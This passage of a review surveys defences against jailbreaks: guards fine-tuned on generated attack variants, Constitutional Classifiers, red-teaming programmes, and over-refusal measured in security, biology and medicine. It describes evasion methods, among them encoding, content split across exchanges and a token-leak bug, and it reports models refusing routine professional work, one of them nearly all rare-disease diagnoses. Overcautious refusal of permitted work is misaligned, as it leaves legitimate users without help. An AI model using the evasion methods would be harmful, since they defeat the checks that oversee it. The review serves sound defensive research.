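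The researchers compared five defences. In the first, they fine-tuned the guard on the observed attacks, their variants and an equal number of ordinary prompts. In the second, a model wrote regular expressions, which are text-matching rules, for each known attack and variant. In the third, they trained a logistic regression on prompt embeddings. In the fourth, they left the guard's parameters unchanged but showed it the five known attacks most similar to each prompt before it judged that prompt. In the fifth, a model wrote short reminders of the target's principles, and the system added these reminders to users' prompts.

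After fine-tuning the guard, the researchers reset its threshold so that the system would refuse ordinary prompts as often as before. This keeps the comparison fair, because any guard can block more attacks by blocking more prompts overall.

### What one example per strategy achieved

With one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on known forms and 93.6% on slightly altered ones, averaged over the target models. The altered attacks therefore kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate as the known forms did (6.4% versus 0.4%).

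Peng and colleagues also express the results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. The larger factor is probably imprecise because it depends on how few attacks still succeeded. If the attacks had originally succeeded 40% of the time, 100 requests tested with six strategies on three models would have produced about 680 successes in 1,700 attempts, excluding the one combination of strategy and model that never worked. A 99.6% cut would leave about three successes. Three more would halve the factor, from about 227 to 113, but would lower the percentage cut only to 99.1%.

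Regular expressions also did well on known forms, with a reduction of more than 15-fold from a single example of each strategy. But both they and the embedding-based classifier lost much more of their effectiveness on altered forms than the fine-tuned guard did. Regular expressions are vulnerable because a rule that looks for particular words can miss them when an attacker misspells them. The added reminders sometimes worked better on altered forms than on known ones, perhaps because they refer to the target's principles instead of an attack's wording.

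All five defences generally improved when the developer saw more examples, and the researchers tested up to 25 per strategy. Fine-tuning the guard gave the lowest attack success rates for a given number of examples.

### More variants or more training?

Peng and colleagues then varied the number of generation attempts while keeping one observed example per strategy. With no generated variants, attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard 12% of the time, averaged over known and altered forms. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

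The researchers kept the training set the same size throughout, so this improvement came from having different examples and not simply from more training. When they had fewer variants, they repeated the ones they had, and when they had none, they repeated the observed jailbreak until the set was as large as one made with 1,000 attempts.

Training on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks seems to have helped too. If known and altered forms started with similar success rates, which they may not have, the reported reductions and the final 1.3% would imply a starting rate of roughly 38%. Training on the copies would then have prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks, and replacing the copies with variants would have prevented most of the rest.

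Generation changed both the harmful request and the wording around it, so the control can't show which of these differences mattered. A useful further control would paste 1,000 different requests into the one observed jailbreak, without using a generator to rewrite the rest, and compare training on these examples with training on the same number of full rewrites. If both worked equally well, much of the benefit would come from the list of requests.

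Adding more variants helped the other defences less. It roughly halved the attack success rate against regular expressions and the embedding-based classifier. The reminders worked better than the fine-tuned guard when there were no variants, but they barely improved as the number of variants grew and ended up worse than the guard.

Generator strength had less consistent effects. Peng and colleagues compared generators with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest cut the fine-tuned guard's remaining attack success rate by about 40%, though some stronger generators did worse than weaker ones. The other defences gained little from stronger generators. By comparison, going from no variants to 1,000 attempts cut the fine-tuned guard's remaining rate by almost 90%.

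These experiments cover new requests and altered framings, but not new kinds of attack, because every strategy in the tests had at least one example in the training set. Some altered forms were also quite close to the originals, such as a many-shot attack with more examples. A different code is a larger change, but a guard that had learned to flag any encoded text would still catch it. The researchers could have tested a new kind of attack on the same benchmark by training on five strategies and testing on the sixth.

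Peng and colleagues' proposal assumes that the developer will notice an attack soon after it first works and then block similar attacks, so the defence doesn't have to stop new kinds of attack in advance. They accept that this may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm. It is more suitable when an attacker needs many answers, or tries a new technique on minor harms first, because the developer then has time to respond. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts may design attacks around it, and the fixed attack variants in their benchmark don't test this.

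### Later tests with new requests

Work on a different type of detector also suggests that a new request in a known framing is relatively easy to catch. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, which looks for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activations. On most of the models tested, it performed nearly as well on harmful goals left out of its calibration as on familiar ones. This supports the idea that a detector can learn a framing separately from the request. But FrameShield doesn't rely on expanding seeds, so the result doesn't show how well a detector can learn a framing from generated variants.

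The closest later work to a replication of Rapid Response is *Rapid Poison*, in which Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method to study whether attackers could corrupt its training data. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, a newer guard with 12 billion parameters, and used recent Gemini models as generators. They covered PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo, three of the original six strategies.

When trained on uncorrupted data, the guard reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of each strategy. In one later test, it missed 6 of 100 harmful queries and none of 150 PAIR jailbreaks. Zero misses in 150 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.4%, based on the Clopper–Pearson interval.

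These results show that the method can work with a newer guard and newer generators, but they don't show that one example is enough. Huang and colleagues started with 300 jailbreaks from each strategy and generated about three variants of each, while Peng and colleagues attempted up to 1,000 variants of a single jailbreak. The 90% figure is also partly due to the training procedure, because the researchers kept training until the guard reached it. They didn't repeat the comparison between variants and copies, so the most important evidence for expansion still comes from one set of experiments on 2024 models.

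Huang and colleagues write that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards it introduced for its more capable models in 2025. This shows that at least one large developer found the method useful enough to adopt, but not how well it works.

### When attacks change over time

Most attacks a developer faces fall somewhere between known and entirely new, because people copy jailbreaks, change them and pass them on. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. They took the jailbreaks from two public collections. One was a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and they used the votes to estimate how common each jailbreak was on a given day.

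A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, about a 27-fold increase.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, without any new human labels. At a threshold where it flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, about as much as retraining on human labels did. The method works while each new jailbreak resembles earlier ones closely enough for the detector to flag it. The flagged jailbreak then joins the training set and helps the detector recognise the next one. The method fails on an entirely new kind of attack, because the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

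To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that separates a suspicious prompt's framing from its harmful request, puts other known harmful requests into the same framing, and checks whether a model answers them. When this system and the retrained detector were each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the new system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the detector missed 0.2%. But the new system found some machine-generated attacks that the detector missed. It could therefore help supply seeds to a generator, which can only vary attacks that someone has already noticed.

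The low miss rates may partly reflect how the researchers assembled the data. The jailbreaks came from sites where people shared them, while the ordinary prompts came from WildChat, so a detector could gain accuracy by learning differences between the sources. The study also assumes attackers don't know about the detector and excludes attacks spread over several messages. Its data are from 2023, when many jailbreaks were long templates that users copied from one another.

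### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

A more direct test leaves one kind of attack out of the training data and measures how often the detector catches it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this test to AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The researchers grouped the attacks into four families by the method that produced them. For each family, they trained AdvGuard without those attacks and then tested it on them. It caught every attack from three families and 99.9% of those from the fourth.

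In all four families, however, the attacker is trying to obtain a system prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising that intent regardless of the wording. The equivalent test for the bank-password guard would be a new way of disguising a request for the same deceptive message. A guard that has to recognise fraud, malware and weapons requests can't rely on a single shared intent, so AdvGuard's result may not carry over to it.

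The choice of attack can also change how strong a guard appears. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two families of attack on several safeguards, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model. One family uses a genetic search, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the most successful, and the other has a language model write the attacks. The researchers ran each family three times on each of 100 harmful behaviours.

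The genetic search got past the guard in 3% of attempts, and the language model did so in 19%. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with the language model's 24, so the language model's higher success rate can't be explained by trying more prompts. The two methods also rarely succeeded on the same attempts, with both succeeding in only three of the 64 where at least one did. A developer who tested the guard only with the genetic search would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

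### Constitutional Classifiers against held-out attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a wider range of unseen attacks in 2025. They used synthetic data generated from written rules to train input and output classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. The classifiers, fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For the test, the team combined jailbreak techniques from earlier research and its own red teaming with changes such as translation and encoding, then applied them to ten chemical-weapons questions. It removed prompts that strayed too far from the original question and kept only those that drew harmful answers from a model without safety training. Checking the model's answers is stricter than judging the prompt alone, because it shows that each disguised question can still produce the harmful information.

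The main test set contained 5,681 attempts built from techniques and changes that the team had not used to augment the training data. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others were specifically meant to get around classifiers. The guarded system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. No single technique or change obtained answers to all ten questions.

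This is better evidence about new kinds of attack than the Rapid Response benchmark provides, but some features of the test may make the result look stronger than it is:

- The attempts were new to the input classifier but not necessarily to the output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answers, and an answer to a new kind of prompt can look much like one it saw in training.
- Many of the new attacks made the target model write worse answers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these looked more suspicious and were easier to catch.
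- The team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the thresholds had a small advantage on them.

The result is also less precise than it would be with 5,681 independent attempts, where the margin of error around 95% would be about 0.6 points. The attempts all come from ten questions and a limited set of techniques, so they are related in the same way as variants of one seed. The test mainly varies how an attacker asks and provides little evidence about harmful requests that the written rules don't cover.

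An output classifier also has to stop an answer before the harmful part appears. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When the system could judge complete answers, it blocked 96.7% of the attempts and missed 3.3%. In another 117 answers, about 1.2% of the total, harmful text would have appeared before the output classifier stopped the answer, which brings the total failure rate to about 4.5%.

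Larger classifiers, more training data and more types of augmentation all tended to improve detection. Among classifiers that judged inputs, larger ones also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks. The augmentation result is the most relevant to expansion because it suggests that changing prompts in more ways can help even when the test uses other changes. Training the target model itself seemed less promising. In preliminary experiments, the improvement from training on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code.

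### Human attackers

Human attackers can adapt when a defence blocks them, unlike a fixed test set. Before building the system used in the automated test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The team told participants how the system was designed and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this programme had to obtain answers to all ten target questions.

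The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reached half the detail on more than six questions. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

Some questions were much harder than others. At half detail, only four reports obtained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 obtained one to the easiest. A developer who tested only the easiest question would have found many more failures than one who tested only the hardest.

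The prototype's results against human red teamers are impressive, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict to release. The 95% result comes from an automated test of a different, practical system that the red teamers didn't attack.

The attackers also learned to exploit the grading. Many of the best reports used harmless-sounding paraphrases that changed the question, or produced very long answers that collected points by covering many topics. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Another report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that better training data would not have fixed. The error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

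The team then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. An attack counted as successful if the answer had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Safety-trained model | About 14% |
| Safety-trained model with the prototype's input classifier | 2% |
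| Safety-trained model with both of the prototype's classifiers | 0.5% |

Only about 16% of the prompts succeeded even against the model without safety training, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Classifiers trained with the team's improved method did even better on these prompts, with a far lower refusal rate. But participants wrote the prompts to beat the prototype, and people attacking the improved classifiers might have found different weaknesses.

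### Did the 2026 system do better?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported further attacks on the earlier design. These attacks spread out or disguised harmful content so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless when a classifier read them separately. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and another lowered it to 49.0%, so the answers they obtained would often have been less reliable. The loss varied enough that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

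The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the prompt that produced it. The researchers kept the same method for generating synthetic data and added no special training, because their ordinary input classifiers already worked well in this role. This points to a limit of expansion, since more variants of an answer won't give a classifier the missing context that makes the answer harmful.

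The researchers then paid people to attack several systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million queries.

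The difference could be due to chance, because there were only 15 vulnerabilities in total. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if both systems were equally vulnerable and every query were independent, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of appearing in its results. The probability that two or fewer of the 15 would do so is about 0.25. A 95% interval for the new rate runs from about one-twentieth of the old rate to slightly more than twice it.

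Cunningham and colleagues also tested two systems that use less compute. In one, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the other, which they describe as ready for production, the first check is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each newer system.

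| System | Target model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | Probability of so few if the rate had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | – |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.25 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.11 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.15 |

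All three newer systems had lower rates than the earlier design, which is more persuasive than any one comparison. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. That is just below the usual 5% threshold, but the calculation treats three different systems as one.

Assuming that queries are independent is also unrealistic, because one person may find several working versions of the same attack. The true probabilities could therefore be higher.

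The tests also differed in their target models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more to the result. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced half the questions, raised the maximum reward, and gave participants sample questions with their grading rules. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the comparison understates the improvement.

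At rates like these, settling the question this way would take nearly four million queries, divided equally between the two systems. That many queries should yield about 53 vulnerabilities in total, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Another of the team's tests used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, all from people whose exchanges the researchers had never used to train a classifier. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it at random, because one attacker's prompts often share a technique. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best linear probe. However, two people can discover the same technique independently, so the test may still have included techniques that appeared in the training data.

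Participants in the paid programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The programme had also failed to find an attack that made the two-classifier system answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's results therefore depend partly on who took part and what tools they used.

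## What harm can the method itself do?

Training on variants can make a system refuse people who have done nothing wrong. Running a filter adds to the cost of every request. The developer also holds a large collection of malicious prompts, which could help attackers if it leaked and could expose the people whose conversations supplied the seeds.

### Learning words instead of intent

A guard trained on many variants of ten seed prompts can still learn the keyword shortcuts that training on the seeds alone encourages. Some of the clearest measurements come from defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, such as a web page. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), researchers inserted a single word common in attack data into harmless prompts. Refusal rates rose by 40–50%, while matched words that weren't typical of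 attacks had no such effect. This happened with both models fine-tuned to resist attacks and separate guards.

The fine-tuned models also reacted to a task's position. When the researchers joined two harmless tasks, the models often refused the second at rates above 50%, and in some cases at 90%, although they handled the same tasks correctly in isolation. The models may have learned this because injected instructions often follow legitimate ones. A generator that always put the staff-training explanation first and the request last could teach a guard a similar rule.

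Contrast prompts reduce such mistakes, but the model can learn a narrower shortcut instead. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares two trained defences on 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" and "override". StruQ refused about 70% of them, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign, whose training included harmless security documents labelled as safe, refused 3.3–6.7% of the samples on general subjects, but 45–65% of those that also contained security vocabulary.

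Some guards largely avoid the problem. NotInject is a test set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of injection attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own guard and ShieldGemma, an older one, flagged none. Each group seems to contain only 113 prompts, so Granite's errors rose from 2 to 12.

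*PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that NotInject may understate how often detectors block realistic harmless prompts, because its prompts were built around trigger words. *PIDS-Bench* instead uses harmless security-related prompts from public sources, and its authors know of no published remedy for detectors over-blocking such prompts.

A guard could also learn to detect the generator's style instead of malicious content. If one model writes all the malicious examples and people write all the harmless ones, the generator's common phrases will be enough to separate the two groups. A test set from the same generator would not reveal the mistake.

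An experiment by Sharma and colleagues is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. They trained classifiers with and without generated harmless examples, keeping a fixed pool of other harmless texts in both cases. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues think the examples helped the classifiers learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text, but the examples would also have made the generator's style useless as a clue to harmfulness. A developer could test for the problem directly by having the generator paraphrase ordinary user prompts, then checking whether the guard flags the paraphrases more often than the originals.

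Shortcuts can also come from the model the developer turns into a classifier. Sharma and colleagues got worse results starting from a safety-trained model than from one without that training. They suspect the safety-trained model already treated whole subjects, such as explosives, as harmful, which conflicted with the narrower rules they wanted it to learn.

Some over-blocking is deliberate. The input classifier's rule against setting up codes also applies to new languages, whatever the content, so a chemical-weapons filter could block a novelist who asks the model to use an invented language.

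### What the filters cost in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. An improved version, whose broader rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same kind of traffic.

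The average hides a much higher rate for people who ask about chemistry:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

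Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes seem to happen partly because small classifiers don't understand advanced chemistry well enough.

The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from API prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, in which the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. One classifier checks the prompt and the other checks the answer, so prompts make up about 97% of the tokens they process. The estimate doesn't include the cost of generating the training data or training the classifiers.

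The 2026 system uses far less compute, because its linear probe reuses calculations the target model has already made and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that it uses 3.5% as much compute as their version of the earlier design. If that version also added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

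Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That is about a third below the 0.073% that the paper's own comparison of systems gives for the earlier design. The paper instead compares it with the earlier figure of 0.38%, which suggests a fall of 87%. Two intermediate systems, which need more computing power, flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The team also found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so the rate among scientists may again be higher than the average.

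### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms when malicious prompts are rare. Let b be the share of prompts that are malicious, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 100 of a million prompts are malicious and the filter catches 95 of them. If it wrongly flags 0.38% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, it produces about 3,800 false alarms, and only 2.4% of its alerts are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, it produces about 500 false alarms, and 16% of its alerts are correct. The table shows how much the share of correct alerts depends on how common malicious prompts are.

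| Malicious prompts per million | Precision at 0.38% | Precision at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 66% |

These calculations treat both rates as false-positive rates, although some of the flagged prompts in the Anthropic studies may have been malicious. If the 0.05% included correct flags as well as false ones, there would be 500 alerts per million prompts, 95 of them correct, and precision would be 19%.

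Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. In the example with 100 malicious prompts and a false alarm rate of 0.38%, catching all 100 would raise precision from 2.4% to 2.6%, while halving the false alarms would nearly double it. Low precision may be acceptable if an alert only stops one answer, but such alerts would be a poor basis for closing someone's account or reporting them to the police.

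False alarms also add up for individual users. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts a year has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the same chemist may trigger the filter every week while most people never do.

Base rates also matter when choosing seeds. A developer might use a filter's alerts as new seeds because they come from real traffic. At a precision of 2.4%, about 39 of every 40 alerts would be harmless. If nobody read them first, the generator could turn each false alarm into a thousand more examples labelled as malicious, and the next filter would learn to block harmless prompts like these.

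### Refusals in security, biology and medicine

Standard tests of over-refusal are now of little use for comparing current models. Jordan sent six of these models 5,914 prompts, mostly from such tests, and found that the older test sets were close to saturated, with little difference left to measure between models. Results vary much more in studies based on professional work.

#### Security

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to break into) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused no requests about reading logs.

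The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but their rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained it, so roughly 255 of the 291 refusals must have come from prompts without any of the listed words. In their follow-up, prompt embeddings predicted refusals well, scoring 0.827 where 0.5 is chance, while attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572. The models seem to react to a broader resemblance to attacks.

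The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which users said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50.0%, but the published figures imply there were only about ten of them.

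Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have come to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, because attackers often make such claims. Training on variants of the staff-training seeds could strengthen that association unless the contrast prompts include truthful claims of the same kind.

Researchers disagree about what a better system should judge. Campbell and colleagues want models to analyse the user's intent, with more of the conversation as context. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, prefer to judge the technical substance of a request, whatever purpose the user states. They weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex that would be, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Their approach is harder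 to fool by lying about the purpose of a request, but honest users also gain nothing by explaining their purpose.

#### Biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The tests used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that hide a biological hazard in attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones. One routine task was a request for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom development.

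Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model began to reason. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Across the 16 combinations, the refusal rates for the two kinds of task correlated at 0.91, which suggests the filters were reacting to biological language in general.

The comparison favours that conclusion by design, because the routine tasks were full of alarming terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones avoided them and hid the danger in files. The study therefore shows that wording can mislead the filters, but not how often working biologists are refused. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that developers may reasonably disagree about what to refuse.

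Developers need to know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, because retraining the model won't fix a filter. Some tests don't distinguish between the two. For example, *RefusalBench* (2026), another biology test, records content blocked by Amazon's hosting service as a direct refusal by the model.

*BioTIER* (2026) concludes that models can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more across biology as a whole. The 52 models it covers differed by more than 90 percentage points in how reliably they refused dangerous biological questions, but most still answered the large majority of harmless ones.

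#### Medicine

The most extreme figures are for Claude Fable 5. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20.0% of questions about research abstracts. On RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on any of these tests.

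Rewording the RareBench prompt helped little. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the model's role as a system assisting a physician, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. On the licensing questions, basic science made up 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the questions it answered. The researchers could not identify the cause. They asked each question only once, so they can't say how stable the rates are.

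Other medical tests show far fewer refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental-health conversations, Fable 5 refused three (0.5%) and Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), while the other 18 models refused none. Most of Opus 5's refusals involved psychiatric medication or requests written in a clinician's voice. *HealMed* (2026) reports average explicit refusal rates between 0% and 0.44% for four OpenAI and Google models answering medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest average, refusing 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu but none in English.

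None of these studies shows that training on generated variants caused the refusals. They do show that a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse nearly all requests in one specialty, so a developer who adds a new set of variants should measure refusals separately for each profession whose language appears in them.

### Publishing and withholding malicious prompts

A collection of tested jailbreaks is useful to attackers for the same reason it is useful to developers. Jiang and colleagues used WildTeaming both to build training data and to attack models. In 2024, they used it to get harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79.9% of the requests in a standard test, after an average of fewer than nine tries. They released their code and models along with the WildJailbreak dataset, which they describe as open-source.

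Several things limit the danger of that release. The tactics came from conversations in public collections, the target models are now old, and other developers can train on the data. WildJailbreak also pairs its harmful prompts with refusals. Data for training an output classifier is more dangerous to publish because it has to include harmful answers, which can contain the weapon instructions that a prompt only asks for.

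Other teams publish less. Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons rules and the instructions for their classifiers, but not every detail of how they generate data. Jordan promises to release the test items, the judged outcomes and the analysis code, but withholds the models' responses to the harmful prompts. Wintermute and colleagues made two of their 107 tasks public and restricted access to the rest.

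Secrecy also makes the study harder to check. With only two examples available, most readers can't judge whether the 61 routine biology tasks were as legitimate as described, or whether there was good reason for a filter to block some of them. A developer could share the full set with vetted researchers, or publish a list of tactics without the finished prompts. Waiting to publish until a defence is in place also helps, though other companies' models may remain vulnerable.

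### The people behind the seeds

Seeds from real conversations can contain names, employers, medical details or confidential documents, which the generator may copy. If a seed about bank passwords names a real branch manager, that name could appear in hundreds of variants, and a model trained on them might memorise it. Deleting the original conversation would not remove the copies.

The prompt's author may also be at risk. Someone whose conversation appears in a dataset of malicious prompts could be a fraudster, but could equally be a security researcher, a novelist or a person in distress asking about suicide. At the precision calculated above, most people whose prompts a filter flags would be innocent.

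The choice of method affects how much personal material from the seed prompts ends up in the expanded set. WildJailbreak reuses tactics from real prompts but did not have to carry over the users' own requests. Imitation gives the generator the whole seed, so the developer should first replace names and other identifying details. Sharma and colleagues took their harmless training texts from contractors rather than from customers' conversations, although they used those conversations to measure refusals. EU and UK data-protection law covers prompts that identify a living person, even when the prompts are malicious.

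### Where the law limits testing

The clearest legal limit concerns the sexual abuse of children. In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. The Serious Crime Act 2015 also bans possession of written guidance on abusing children. A tester who checks whether a model will produce such material could therefore commit an offence if it does.

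In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, check whether models can generate such images. Without such permission, a developer can't use the usual procedure of sending variants to a model, collecting the harmful outputs and training a filter on them.
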